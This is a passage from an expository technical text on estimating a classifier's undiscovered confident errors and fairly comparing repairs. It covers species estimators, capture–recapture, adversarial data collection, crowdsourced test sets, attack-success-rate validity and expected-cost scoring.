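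Weighting fails when part of the pool is never searched. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) derives both the weights and the resulting bias. On average, the estimated error rate is too low by the number of errors in the unsearched part divided by the size of the pool. If the developers label only white animals, their estimate will average 80 errors in 1,000 pictures instead of 100, however many white animals they label.

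The usual remedy is to give every item at least a small chance of selection, for example by making one pick in ten completely at random. This removes the bias but can leave the estimate very unstable. With 100 picks, about ten are random, and the chance that any of them is a black cat is only 18%. If one is, it counts as 100 errors in the estimate. The estimate is right on average over many runs, but a single run will usually leave out the black cats and occasionally greatly overstate their number.

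*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that can reduce this kind of noise. The method has a second model label the whole pool, uses those labels to predict which items the first model gets wrong, and corrects the estimate for the difference between the predicted errors in the sample and in the pool. If the correlation between the uncorrected estimate and the correction term is ρ, the best version of the correction multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.8 would cut the variance to 36% of its original value. The method also provides confidence intervals, but their guarantee holds only for large samples. If the second model also mistakes white dogs for cats, its labels won't help with that blind spot.

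Most searches for confident errors can't be corrected this way afterwards. Bansal and Weld's coverage search always takes the item with the largest expected gain, so every other item has zero probability of being chosen at that step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that such rules are easy to randomise, but someone has to do that before the search begins. When crowd workers write new inputs, there is no fixed pool from which to calculate probabilities.

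### How many kinds of error are missing

An audit may put the error rate at 10% without showing whether the errors belong to two blind spots or 20. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. If they caught many species only once, they have probably missed others.

Alan Turing turned this idea into an estimator during the Second World War while working on the Enigma codes, and I. J. Good later published it. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next find is of a new kind is

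f₁ / n,

where n is the number of finds and f₁ is the number of kinds found exactly once. Suppose the developers sort 50 confident errors into kinds, and ten kinds occur only once. The chance that the next error is of a new kind is then about 10/50 = 0.2. To see why, set aside each of the 50 errors in turn and ask whether its kind occurs among the other 49. For ten of them, it doesn't.

In statistics, the missing mass is the combined probability of all the unseen kinds (*Rarity of Singletons Matters*, 2026). Böhme brought the estimator to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which cites a proof that the estimator's mean squared error is below 1/n for a sample of size n. With 50 errors, the typical deviation is less than about 0.14, so an estimate of 0.2 is fairly rough.

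Anne Chao's estimator gives the number of missing kinds instead of their combined probability:

unseen kinds = f₁² / (2 · f₂),

where f₂ is the number of kinds found exactly twice. Suppose the 50 errors comprise ten kinds found once, five found twice and three that account for the remaining 30 errors. The estimate is 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 unseen kinds, in addition to the 18 already found. Together with the Good–Turing result, this suggests that the missing kinds make up about 2% of the errors each. If only two kinds had occurred twice, the estimate would be 25. Chao's formula is best read as a lower limit, because a sample contains hardly any trace of extremely rare kinds.

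Both estimates depend on what counts as a kind. If the developers divide white dogs by breed, pose and background, almost every error will be the only one of its kind, and the estimated chance of finding a new kind will approach 1. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies both estimators to text written by language models and groups texts by the words they share. This may separate paraphrases that a person would group together, which increases the number of kinds seen once. The paper therefore treats its estimates as upper limits on how much remains to be found. Estimates from before and after a repair are comparable only if the developers use the same grouping rules for both.

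Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose f₁/n for deciding when to release software. They treat each report from a test user as a draw and each distinct defect as a kind. The formula estimates the chance that a new user meets a defect nobody has reported. It is an upper bound only on average, though they describe it as never understating the risk. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true value averaged 7.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of samples, so a cautious team would need to add a margin to it.

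Testers who have found no errors can still use the formula by counting kinds of program behaviour instead. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the chance of the next test showing a new kind of behaviour is then an upper limit on the chance of it exposing an error. For a classifier, this would require groups of inputs on which the model is either always right or always wrong, and such groups are hard to define in advance.

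The most important assumption is that the errors found are a random sample of those the user cares about. All 50 errors Search A found were on white dogs, so no kind occurs exactly once and the Good–Turing estimate is zero, even though 20% of the model's errors are on black cats. The formula only describes what Search A would find if it continued in the same way, which is more errors on white dogs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make the same point about fuzzers, programs that test software with generated inputs. How often a fuzzer triggers a defect depends on how it generates inputs and doesn't show how many users will encounter that defect. The same is true of errors that TextFooler provokes by swapping words.

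### Overlap between two searches

Ecologists also estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have applied this method, called capture–recapture, to the defects that independent inspectors find. If two searches find n₁ and n₂ errors, of which m are the same, the estimated total is

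N = n₁ · n₂ / m.

Suppose one search finds 40 errors and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second search found 12 of the first one's 40 errors, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all errors, the total is 100. The two searches together found 58 different errors, so about 42 have not been found. With numbers this small, a 95% interval for the total runs from roughly 65 to 130 even if the assumptions hold.

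The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that whether one finds an error doesn't change the chance that the other will. This is often untrue, because some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose 50 of 100 errors are easy to find and 50 are hard. The first search finds 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, for a total of 40. The second finds 50% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, for a total of 30. They should have about 18 errors in common (17.5 easy ones and 0.5 hard ones), so the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 18, or about 67. Together the searches found 52 different errors, so the developers would conclude that they were missing 15 when they were missing 48.

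The estimate leaves out errors that neither search can reach. Suppose the errors include 80 white dogs and some black cats, and both searches pick white dogs at random but ignore black cats. If the searches found 40 and 30 errors, about 15 would appear in both sets, and the estimate would be 80, which omits all the black cats. Two algorithms that rely on the same image features and confidence scores could easily share this weakness.

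When two searches tend to find different errors, a capture–recapture estimate comes out too high rather than too low. In Beat the Machine, crowd workers and the standard check tended to find different errors, so an estimate from those two sources would probably have been too high.

Developers can avoid both problems by making one of the two searches a random audit of the same pool. A random draw doesn't favour easy errors, so the share of the audit's errors that the other search had already found is a fair estimate of that search's recall. If an audit turns up 30 errors and 12 of them are among the 40 in the discovered set, the search has found about 40% of the errors in the pool, whatever method it used. The drawback is that an audit needs many labels when errors are rare. Finding 30 errors takes about 300 labels at an error rate of 10%, and about 3,000 at 1%.

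### Estimating missing inputs from duplicates

*Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization* (Chung, Haas and colleagues, 2018), also published as *Unknown Examples & Machine Learning Model Generalization*, applied species estimation to training data. Its method looks for missing examples instead of errors, so it needs no oracle or test data. It does need a training set combined from several overlapping sources, because it uses the number of duplicates to estimate how thoroughly the sources have covered the population.

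Let n be the number of records before removing duplicates, c the number of distinct examples and f₁ the number that occur once. The estimated share of the population covered is C = 1 − f₁/n, and the estimated number of distinct examples is

D = c/C + f₁ · γ²/C,

where γ² measures how unevenly the examples occur. If 1,000 records contain 600 distinct examples and 300 of those occur once, C is 0.7. With evenly common examples, D is 600/0.7, or about 857, so some 257 are missing. If γ² is 0.5, D rises to about 1,071 and the number missing nearly doubles to 471.

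Chung and colleagues make this estimate separately for different ranges of the feature that correlates best with the label. In ranges where many examples seem to be missing, they either give more weight to the existing training examples or generate synthetic ones. One test used 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, with the same colour bias in the training data as in the running example. Reweighting helped only a little, since there were almost no black cats to reweight. Adding synthetic examples in the chosen ranges worked well, but adding them at random did not, which is some evidence that the estimates correctly identified where examples were missing.

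Crowd workers supplied the real data, which consisted of 471 records of basketball players' heights and weights, including duplicates, and 300 records of film budgets and revenues. Synthetic examples made predictions more accurate for the films but made little difference for the players. These tests measure the retrained model's accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence that the estimated number of missing examples was correct.

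Chung and colleagues expect the method to work when the missing examples resemble ones the sources rarely supplied. If every source leaves out black cats for the same reason, the number of duplicates among the other pictures is little help in estimating how many black cats are missing. Even a correct count of missing examples wouldn't show how many of them the model would get wrong.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

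A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the probability of a bad answer is more informative than a single pass or fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that each test query produces a particular unwanted output. Even when no output in the test was bad, some queries were more likely than others to produce one. The paper uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the probability for the worst query in a much larger set.

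They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high. Suppose the probability exceeds 0.03% for one query in 100 and 1.8% for one in 1,000. Then −ln p is about 8 and 4, so it halves with each tenfold increase in rarity. Continuing the pattern gives 2 for one query in 10,000 and 1 for one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 14% and 37%. A failure that would hardly ever occur in a test of 1,000 queries could therefore happen fairly often on the worst query in 100,000.

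Most of Jones and colleagues' tests used requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, sent to Claude models that are now old. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The absolute error averaged less than 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

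These results mostly concern the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

This approach extends to failures too rare for the audits Kaur analyses, but only by assuming that the pattern in the ten highest scores continues. Jones and colleagues never tested it beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and they acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to the test set and lack uncertainty estimates. The method also requires naming the behaviour in advance, so it could forecast how often a model will make a known kind of confident error, but not which other kinds exist.

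### When the inputs change

All these estimates apply only to the source the test items came from. Suppose the repaired model gets every picture of a black cat wrong and every other picture right. An audit in which 2% of the pictures show black cats finds an error rate of 2%. If the model is then used in a region where 10% of the pictures show black cats, its error rate rises to 10%, although the model and its accuracy on each kind of picture are unchanged.

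The developers can correct for this if they know the new proportions. The overall error rate is Σ π_k · e_k, where π_k is the share of inputs of kind k and e_k is the model's error rate on them. They can keep the error rates from the audit and update the shares, which amounts to counting each black cat in the audit five times. But this only works for kinds that the audit included, because the developers have no measured error rate for the others.

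It also assumes that the error rate within each kind stays the same. Chung and colleagues make a related assumption, that the relationship between inputs and labels doesn't change. That assumption fails for a contract in which a familiar word has acquired a special meaning. Even when it holds, the error rate within a kind can change if the kinds are too broad. Chen gives the example of a classifier trained to recognise dog breeds from pictures of adult dogs and then shown puppies. A puppy has the same correct label as an adult of its breed, but an audit that recorded only the breed would give the wrong error rate for each breed.

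Species estimates are harder to adjust for a different population, because nobody knows which kinds of error are missing or how common they will be there. A Good–Turing estimate of 0.2 could become 0.02 or 0.6. Capture–recapture estimates the number of errors in one pool, which may differ from the number in a new pool.

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They suggest using past queries or a small trial with real users to get a representative test set. They also note that people may change what they ask as they learn what a model can do, and that attackers may adapt to it. They propose repeating the forecasts while the model is in use. That would help with gradual changes, but a sudden change would affect users before it appeared in the data.

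## Comparing repairs that relied on different searches

An audit's results apply only to the source its sample came from, and a published reduction in errors has the same limitation. If one paper reports that its repair removed 80% of a model's confident errors and another reports 85%, the second repair isn't necessarily better, because each team has usually counted the kind of error that its own search finds.

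### How the search affects the percentage

In the running example, the repair that corrected the white dogs reduced confident errors from 100 to 20, a reduction of 80%. If the developers had searched only the pictures that the original model called cats, they would have counted 80 errors before the repair and none after it, a reduction of 100%. If they had searched only the pictures it called dogs, they would have counted 20 errors both times, a reduction of 0%. At a confidence threshold of 0.95, they would have counted no errors.

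The query budget matters too. Maurer and Bennette let each search label a tenth of its pool, while Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed a fifth. A search that stops early tends to collect the errors that are easiest to find, and those may also be the easiest to repair. Two teams whose oracles label the same picture differently will disagree about whether the model made an error. The inputs a search may use can matter even more. Lippmann and colleagues reported a reduction of 56% for altered words and 14% for altered letters.

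### A cross-test

Two teams can reduce this uncertainty by testing their repairs on each other's errors. Suppose teams A and B start with the same model. Each team searches one part of its data for errors to learn from and a separate part for errors to test on. In the test part, each team finds 100 confident errors, and the two sets don't overlap.

| Model | Team A's errors remaining | Team B's errors remaining |
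|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 |
| After repair A | 20 | 85 |
| After repair B | 90 | 15 |

Team A can truthfully report a reduction of 80%, and team B one of 85%. But repair A removed only 15% of the errors team B found, and repair B removed only 10% of the errors team A found. The five-point difference between the published figures doesn't show which repair is better.

If the teams pool the two sets, the repairs tie at 105 of the 200 errors remaining, but only because the searches found equal numbers of errors. If team A had searched longer and found 300 errors, and each repair still left the same share of each set, repair A would leave 60 + 85 = 145 of the 400 pooled errors, a reduction of 64%. Repair B would leave 270 + 15 = 285, a reduction of 29%. If team B had found 300 errors and team A 100, repair B would win by a similar margin. A team could win a pooled comparison just by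 searching more. Averaging each repair's two percentage reductions avoids this, but it gives both kinds of error equal weight, even if one is ten times as common in use.

### What a common random audit adds

A random audit shows how common each kind of error is. Suppose someone outside both teams labels 2,000 random inputs and finds that the original model made 100 confident errors on them. The auditor sorts these errors by whether they resemble the errors team A found, those team B found, or neither, then runs both repaired models on all 2,000 inputs.

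| Confident errors in the audit | Original | After repair A | After repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like team A's | 60 | 12 | 54 |
| Like team B's | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Like neither | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Caused by the repair | – | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 57 | 79 |

Repair A is now ahead, with a reduction of 43% compared with 21% for repair B. Each repair did about equally well on its own team's errors, but team A's errors are three times as common. McNemar's test for the difference between the two repaired models gives a z between 2.4 and 2.8, depending on how much their remaining errors overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

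The last two kinds of error in the table can't appear in a cross-test. Both searches missed the 20 errors that don't resemble either team's. Because both discovered sets contain only inputs that the original model got wrong, they can't reveal new errors caused by a repair. The auditor should also sample from all inputs, not just from the original model's confident predictions, because retraining can make a model confident about inputs it used to be unsure about.

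The cross-test is still needed alongside the audit. The audit contains only 20 errors like team B's, too few for a precise estimate, while the cross-test contains 100. If those errors are rare but dangerous, the cross-test is the better evidence about them.

### Separating the search from the retraining

Even a perfect common test wouldn't show why one repair did better. Team A may have had a better search, a better way of turning errors into training data, or both. To separate the two, researchers can combine each team's search with each team's retraining method and test the four resulting models on the same hidden inputs.

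Suppose the original model makes 200 confident errors on the hidden test. One retraining method adds the discovered errors, correctly labeled, to the training data, and the other adds new examples that people wrote after studying those errors.

| Errors remaining, out of 200 | Relabelled errors | Newly written examples |
|---|---|---|
| Search by team A | 150 | 110 |
| Search by team B | 130 | 120 |

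The choice of retraining method changes the average number of remaining errors by 25 (115 with newly written examples, 140 with relabelled errors), while the choice of search changes it by only five (130 with team A's, 125 with team B's). Team B's search leaves 20 fewer errors than team A's when both teams retrain on relabelled errors, but 10 more when both use written examples. A comparison of the searches should therefore use the same retraining method for both. If team A published its search with written examples and team B published its search with relabelled errors, readers would see reductions of 45% and 35% and might conclude that team A had the better search.

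Writing new examples removes another 40 errors after team A's search but only 10 after team B's. Statisticians call this dependence on the search an interaction, and it means that neither search is better in general. Interactions are harder to establish than average differences. If each cell is the mean of five retrained models with a standard deviation of 10 errors, the standard error is about 4.5 for the average difference between the searches and about 9 for the interaction. The average difference of five errors could easily be chance, but the interaction of 30 probably isn't.

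Published experiments usually fill only one row or one column of such a table. Han and colleagues compared several searches with one way of retraining, and Lippmann and colleagues turned the errors from one search into training data in several ways. Either design can show which option works best under its own conditions, but not whether the result would hold with another search or retraining method.

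### Test sets built against one model

A discovered set contains only errors made by the model that the team searched, so it is biased against that model. Any other model of similar quality will get some of the items right, even without a repair.

A large question-answering experiment by Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, gives an idea of the size of this effect. Crowd workers wrote questions intended to make the language model BERT answer wrongly. On a test set of such questions, BERT got none exactly right. A version of BERT trained on about half of the original data, and none of the new questions, got 8.4% exactly right. (The paper prints the same figure for another model, ELECTRA, so one of the two may be a copying mistake.) RoBERTa, a model the workers had not tried to fool, got 7.3% right after training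 on all of the original data.

In the cross-test above, repair B removed 10% of team A's errors. If retraining without new data removes about 8%, repair B has hardly helped with those errors. Each team should therefore include a model retrained on the original data as a control.

The same unfairness can change the ranking of different models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used four ordinary test sets, two on whether one sentence follows from another and two on common sense. The researchers used each of 18 models in turn to filter these sets. They trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from the model's internal representation of each item, then removed the items that the classifiers usually got right. They tested all 18 models on the remaining items.

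The filtered sets were harder for almost every model. On MNLI, one of the sentence tasks, most models had scored 80–90%, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Models did disproportionately badly on the sets they had filtered themselves, where nearly all of them fell in the ranking, often by several places, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed from one filter to the next. Phang and colleagues point out that some of this instability may be noise, because scores on the hardest sets were so close that a few answers could change a model's rank.

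They also found that filtering with stronger models left more items on which human annotators had disagreed. Choosing items that a model gets wrong therefore also favors items with questionable labels, and a comparison on those items may depend on which model happens to agree with the majority of annotators.

### Training on questions written to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, the approach used in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, people see a model's answers as they write inputs and try to make it fail. Beat the Machine was an early, related approach. The resulting data can be used for testing or training, and two studies from 2021 examined its value for training. The models are old now, but the study designs are still useful examples of how to compare searches.

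Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned workers to write questions that would fool BERT, to write questions that would fool ELECTRA, or to write questions without seeing any model. All the workers wrote about the same Wikipedia passages. From the BERT group, the researchers built one training set of questions that had fooled the model and another drawn at random from all the group's questions. They then took the same number of questions about each passage from the workers who had seen no model. The random sample let them separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that succeeded.

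The table shows the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that were exact after the researchers added each set of about 11,300 questions to its original training data. The figures are averages over ten runs, except for the original model.

| Added training data | Test: fooled BERT | Test: random from BERT group | Test: written without a model | Test: original questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 28.6 | 32.7 | 73.5 |
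| Fooled BERT | 49.5 | 61.6 | 58.3 | 72.6 |
| Random from BERT group | 47.6 | 69.2 | 71.1 | 72.8 |
| Written without a model | 41.5 | 67.3 | 75.0 | 73.0 |

In this cross-test, each kind of training data worked best on its own kind of test question. On questions that had fooled BERT, wrong answers fell by 46% after training on such questions and by 37% after training on questions written without a model. On questions written without a model, the reductions were 38% and 63%, respectively. Two teams that each published only the test matching their own training data could both claim to have the better method.

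None of the additions helped on the original questions. Kaushik and colleagues also tested models on 12 question collections from other sources. Models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse on these than models trained on ordinary questions, but usually did better on adversarial questions from an earlier study. Their advantage was therefore mostly limited to questions that people had written to fool a model.

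Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of questions. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds to see whether the benefits would take more than one round to appear. Workers read one of ten passages and wrote statements that either followed from it or didn't. One group saw no model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round.

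For the main test, the researchers and five invited experts wrote 1,000 statements about the same passages without using a model. They had 15 people label each statement and removed 21 because too few people chose the intended answer. None of the three methods had produced this test, so its construction didn't favour any of them.

In the first four rounds, the statements written without a model gave the best results. By round 20, the retrained opponent had led to the best model, with 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements. The ranking depended on how much data the researchers collected, so a study that stopped after three rounds would have reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained every final model with five random seeds, and the main difference was statistically significant.

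The same trend appeared in a pool of held-out statements from all three groups. This is weaker support, because about two-thirds of the pool came from people trying to fool a model. On two established test sets with different passages, the three methods did about equally well. The gain at round 20 is therefore good evidence that the method covered these ten passages better, but not that it produced a generally more reliable model.

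### Equal amounts of data at unequal cost

Both studies gave each method a similar amount of data, but the data didn't cost the same. Wallace and colleagues estimate that a statement from the group with the retrained opponent cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. A comparison at equal cost would match 10 rounds of that method with 20 rounds of ordinary writing. They say their method is still better value in the long run, because accuracy with ordinary statements levelled off early.

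The gap in the question-answering experiment was larger. Workers earned 75 cents for five questions, plus 15 cents for each one that fooled the model. The BERT group wrote about 50,000 questions, and about 13,600 that had fooled BERT went into the final data. Each of these 13,600 cost roughly 70 cents in wages, including the pay for questions that didn't fool BERT, compared with 15 cents for an ordinary question. The same money would have paid for more than four times as many ordinary training questions.

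Lippmann and colleagues likewise added equal numbers of human-written and model-written texts, although the human ones cost about 23 times as much. Comparing equal amounts of data is the right way to find out which kind of text a model learns more from. A team with a fixed budget also needs a comparison at equal total cost, including unsuccessful queries, rejected texts, checking and computing. That requires a separate experiment, because spending 23 times as much on model-written texts wouldn't necessarily bring 23 times the benefit.

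### Google's CATS4ML challenge

A competition can make searches more comparable by giving everyone the same pool of examples and the same scoring rule. Google's CATS4ML challenge (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning) did this in early 2021. Under the rules Aroyo and Paritosh describe, participants searched Open Images, an existing public collection, for pictures that image classifiers would get wrong, and could not alter the pictures. They submitted each picture with one of a fixed list of labels, such as "bird" or "nurse", and earned points when human votes on that label disagreed with the average score of several models.

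*Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) reports that ten people submitted 10,668 different picture-label pairs that met the rules. Raters in the United States, India and Canada judged each pair, and a second group in the United States and India judged most of them again. The researchers considered a label clear if at least 66% of the ratings agreed.

No clear answer existed for 38.5% of the pairs, so nobody could say whether a model had made an error on them. Six Google models then labelled the 6,564 clear pairs. All six were right on 27.2% of these, and all six were wrong on 10.8%. The error count is therefore 4,780 if one mistaken model is enough and 710 if all six must be wrong. Requiring all six to be wrong is a weaker condition than it sounds, because the models were variants of one design and probably shared weaknesses. Parrish and colleagues also counted disagreements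 between models and people without applying a confidence threshold, so these are not strictly counts of confident errors.

The wording of the question also affected the raters' answers. The first group said whether a label applied to a picture, while the second saw a machine's prediction and said whether it was correct. The majority verdict changed for 35.8% of the picture-label pairs that both groups judged. Nearly all of these changes were between a clear answer and an unclear one, and only 15 pairs switched between a clear yes and a clear no. Raters in different countries sometimes disagreed as well. For one picture, 92% of the American raters accepted the label "bird", while 86% of the Indian raters were unsure.

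Two teams that use different raters, or ask the same raters different questions, could count quite different numbers of errors in the same pictures. They can reduce this problem by using the same labels for both repairs and reporting unclear items separately.

*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* presents a benchmark based on the challenge. The challenge's submissions were spread very unevenly across labels, with about a quarter concerning birds and fewer than one in 200 concerning nurses. A score on all the submissions would therefore mostly measure how well a repair fixed errors on birds and a few other popular labels, regardless of which pictures the model is given in use.

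### When two success rates measure different things

Safety researchers have a similar problem when they test whether people can make an AI system misbehave. They often compare systems, or claim that a fix worked, using the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of these comparisons don't support the conclusions people draw.

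They argue that two success rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and each reported rate measures its quantity accurately. To illustrate the first condition, they note that nobody would compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, however many patients took part. They found a published comparison with the same flaw. It reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for the other, but the first figure was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt and the second on a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of counting as a success, the chance that at least one of 392 does is 98%.

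Comparisons of repairs can be distorted when teams search for failures differently. Suppose a language model gives a confident wrong answer 20% of the time on every question in a test, and a repair halves that to 10%. A team that asks each question once will report a reduction of 50%. A team that asks each question ten times and counts it as failed if any answer is wrong will see failures fall from 89% to 65%, a reduction of 27%. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the change in how often a single answer is wrong, and the second measures the change in how often at least one of ten answers is wrong.

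A judge's mistakes can break the second condition even when two teams count in the same way. If α is the true rate, the expected reported rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of true successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But its mistakes are of different kinds. With a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, the reported rate is 46%, and with 0.90 and 0.30 it is 60%. A difference of 14 points appears although the systems are equally safe.

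A repair that changes how a model writes, for example by making it hedge more or give longer answers, could easily cause an automatic grader to make different mistakes on the repaired model than on the original. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the grader's accuracy separately for each system, so a team that claims a repair should check a sample of the grader's decisions from both before and after it.

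They also object to tests whose items don't match what the test is supposed to measure. In one collection, ten prompts were meant to violate a provider's rules on political activity. In their judgment, only one clearly broke the rules, and two clearly did not.

The argument is convincing for the cases they examine, but they chose those cases as illustrations and didn't estimate how many published comparisons have such flaws. They also exempt tests that only look for examples of failure. A search that finds one serious blind spot is useful even if nobody can compare its success rate with that of another search.

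### A protocol for comparing two repairs

Teams that want to know whose repair is better can combine these precautions:

1. Both teams start from the same trained model and agree on the threshold, the way of measuring confidence and the rule for counting an error before anyone searches.
2. Each team gets the same total budget, which has to cover labels, failed queries, writing, checking, computing and staff time. If they can afford it, they repeat the comparison at a larger budget, since the ranking may change.
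3. Before the searches begin, an outsider draws a random test set from the deployment distribution and keeps near-duplicates of its items out of the teams' data. Several people label each item, and the outsider reports unclear ones separately. The teams never see this set, and the outsider uses it only after both repairs are final.
4. Each team applies its search to a reserved part of the data and hands over the errors it finds. The outsider tests both repairs on both sets and reports all four results without pooling them.
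5. Each team retrains its model at least five times with different random seeds. The outsider does the same with two controls, one that adds no data and one that spends the same budget on randomly chosen examples.
6. Someone who had no part in either repair runs a different kind of search, with equal budgets, on the original model and on both repaired ones. The outsider then tests all three models on all three sets of errors, so that no model is the only one to face errors selected against it.

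If the teams also want to know whether the search or the retraining made the difference, they need to test the two missing combinations of search and retraining method.

The last step matters because both teams know what their own searches target and may have designed their repairs around it, even unintentionally. Suppose the new search finds 50 errors in the original model, 48 after repair A and 30 after repair B, but repair A does better on the random test. Repair A is the better choice for ordinary use if none of its remaining errors are especially harmful. Repair B may be safer if users are likely to enter the kind of input the new search targets. The outsider should report both results, and the teams should decide before the test which one matters more for the model's intended use.

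Someone comparing two published papers can't follow the whole protocol. But if both teams started from the same model and released their repaired models and the errors they found, anyone can run the cross-test for little more than the cost of computing.

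## Whether one score could serve every case

The outsider in that protocol can end up with conflicting results. To choose between the repairs, the teams have to decide how bad each kind of error is. If they give each kind a number for its severity, they can combine the results into one score, the expected harm per input. This is the best candidate for a common measure because it depends on what goes wrong in use rather than on how anyone searched for errors.

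### Expected cost

Suppose a model answers when its confidence reaches the threshold τ and otherwise refers the case to a human reviewer, so every wrong answer it gives is a confident error. A user sets a price E for each confident error, R for each referral and L for each right answer lost because the model withheld it. The expected cost is

cost = E · e + R · r + L · l,

where e, r and l are the shares of inputs in the deployment distribution on which these things happen. If reviewers quickly supply the right answer, L can be zero.

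Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, trace the idea to a 1957 paper on character recognition by C. K. Chow, which penalized both wrong answers and rejected characters. Cost-sensitive classification extends it by setting a separate penalty for each combination of true class and decision, so that calling a dog a cat can carry a larger penalty than the reverse. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) treats abstaining as one more decision with its own penalty. The utility formula of Lakkaraju and colleagues also includes a penalty, but it applies to labels during a search and doesn't measure how much errors harm the people who use the model.

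The penalties assigned to reviews and errors also determine when a model should refer a case. If a review has a penalty of 1 and an error has a penalty of 5, referring is better whenever the chance of an error is above one in five, so the model should answer only when its confidence is at least 0.80. The original model in the running example answers all 1,000 pictures and makes 100 errors, for a total penalty of 500. Dividing its log-odds by 4 eliminated its confident errors, but it also sends every picture to a reviewer, which doubles the total penalty to 1,000. Correcting the white dogs reduces the total penalty to 100.

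Expected cost is closely related to proper scoring rules, which are scores that are best in expectation when a model reports its true probabilities. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, explain that one can construct such a rule by taking the cost of the decision that is best according to the stated probabilities. Each set of costs gives a different rule.

Familiar measures imply a judgment about how serious each kind of mistake is. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that ranking two-class models by accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. Researchers who report only accuracy therefore make this judgment, even if they don't intend to. The Brier score is proportional to the average loss over all possible ratios of seriousness between the two kinds of mistake, with equal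 weight on each ratio. (The paper's printed formula omits a factor of two, which doesn't affect any ranking.) Log loss, another proper scoring rule, puts more weight on extreme ratios.

Ferrer and Ramos also argue that separate measures don't show users which system to deploy when one has a lower calibration error and another has a lower error rate. Users can choose by comparing the systems' expected costs, provided they know what cost to assign to each kind of error.

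### When users disagree about prices

Suppose two models process the same 1,000 inputs. Model P makes 20 confident errors and refers 300 cases to reviewers, while Model Q makes 60 confident errors and refers 50. Each review costs 1 unit, and reviewers always find the right answer.

| Price of a confident error | Total cost of P | Total cost of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 340 | 170 |
| 6.25 | 425 | 425 |
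| 20 | 700 | 1,250 |

A shop that sorts product photos might use the first row and a hospital the last, and they would be right to choose different models. P refers 250 more cases than Q and makes 40 fewer errors, so it needs 6.25 extra reviews for each error it avoids. This ratio is more useful than either total because users only have to decide whether avoiding an error is worth more or less to them than 6.25 reviews.

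The break-even price is an estimate. If P and Q make their errors on different inputs, a 95% interval for the difference of 40 errors runs from about 23 to 57, so the break-even price could be anywhere from about 4 to 11, even if the numbers of referrals were exact. It also depends on the weight given to correct answers lost through referral. Suppose P would have been right on 240 of its 300 referred cases and Q on 30 of its 50, and the delay in each of those 270 cases counts for another 1. The break-even price then rises to 11.5.

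With those figures, each model has 80 wrong labels in total, including the ones it refers, so P and Q could be the same model with two different thresholds. A developer who moved from Q to P could truthfully claim to have removed two-thirds of the confident errors, even though no labels had changed. The new threshold would be worthwhile for the hospital, but the model would be no better at the task.

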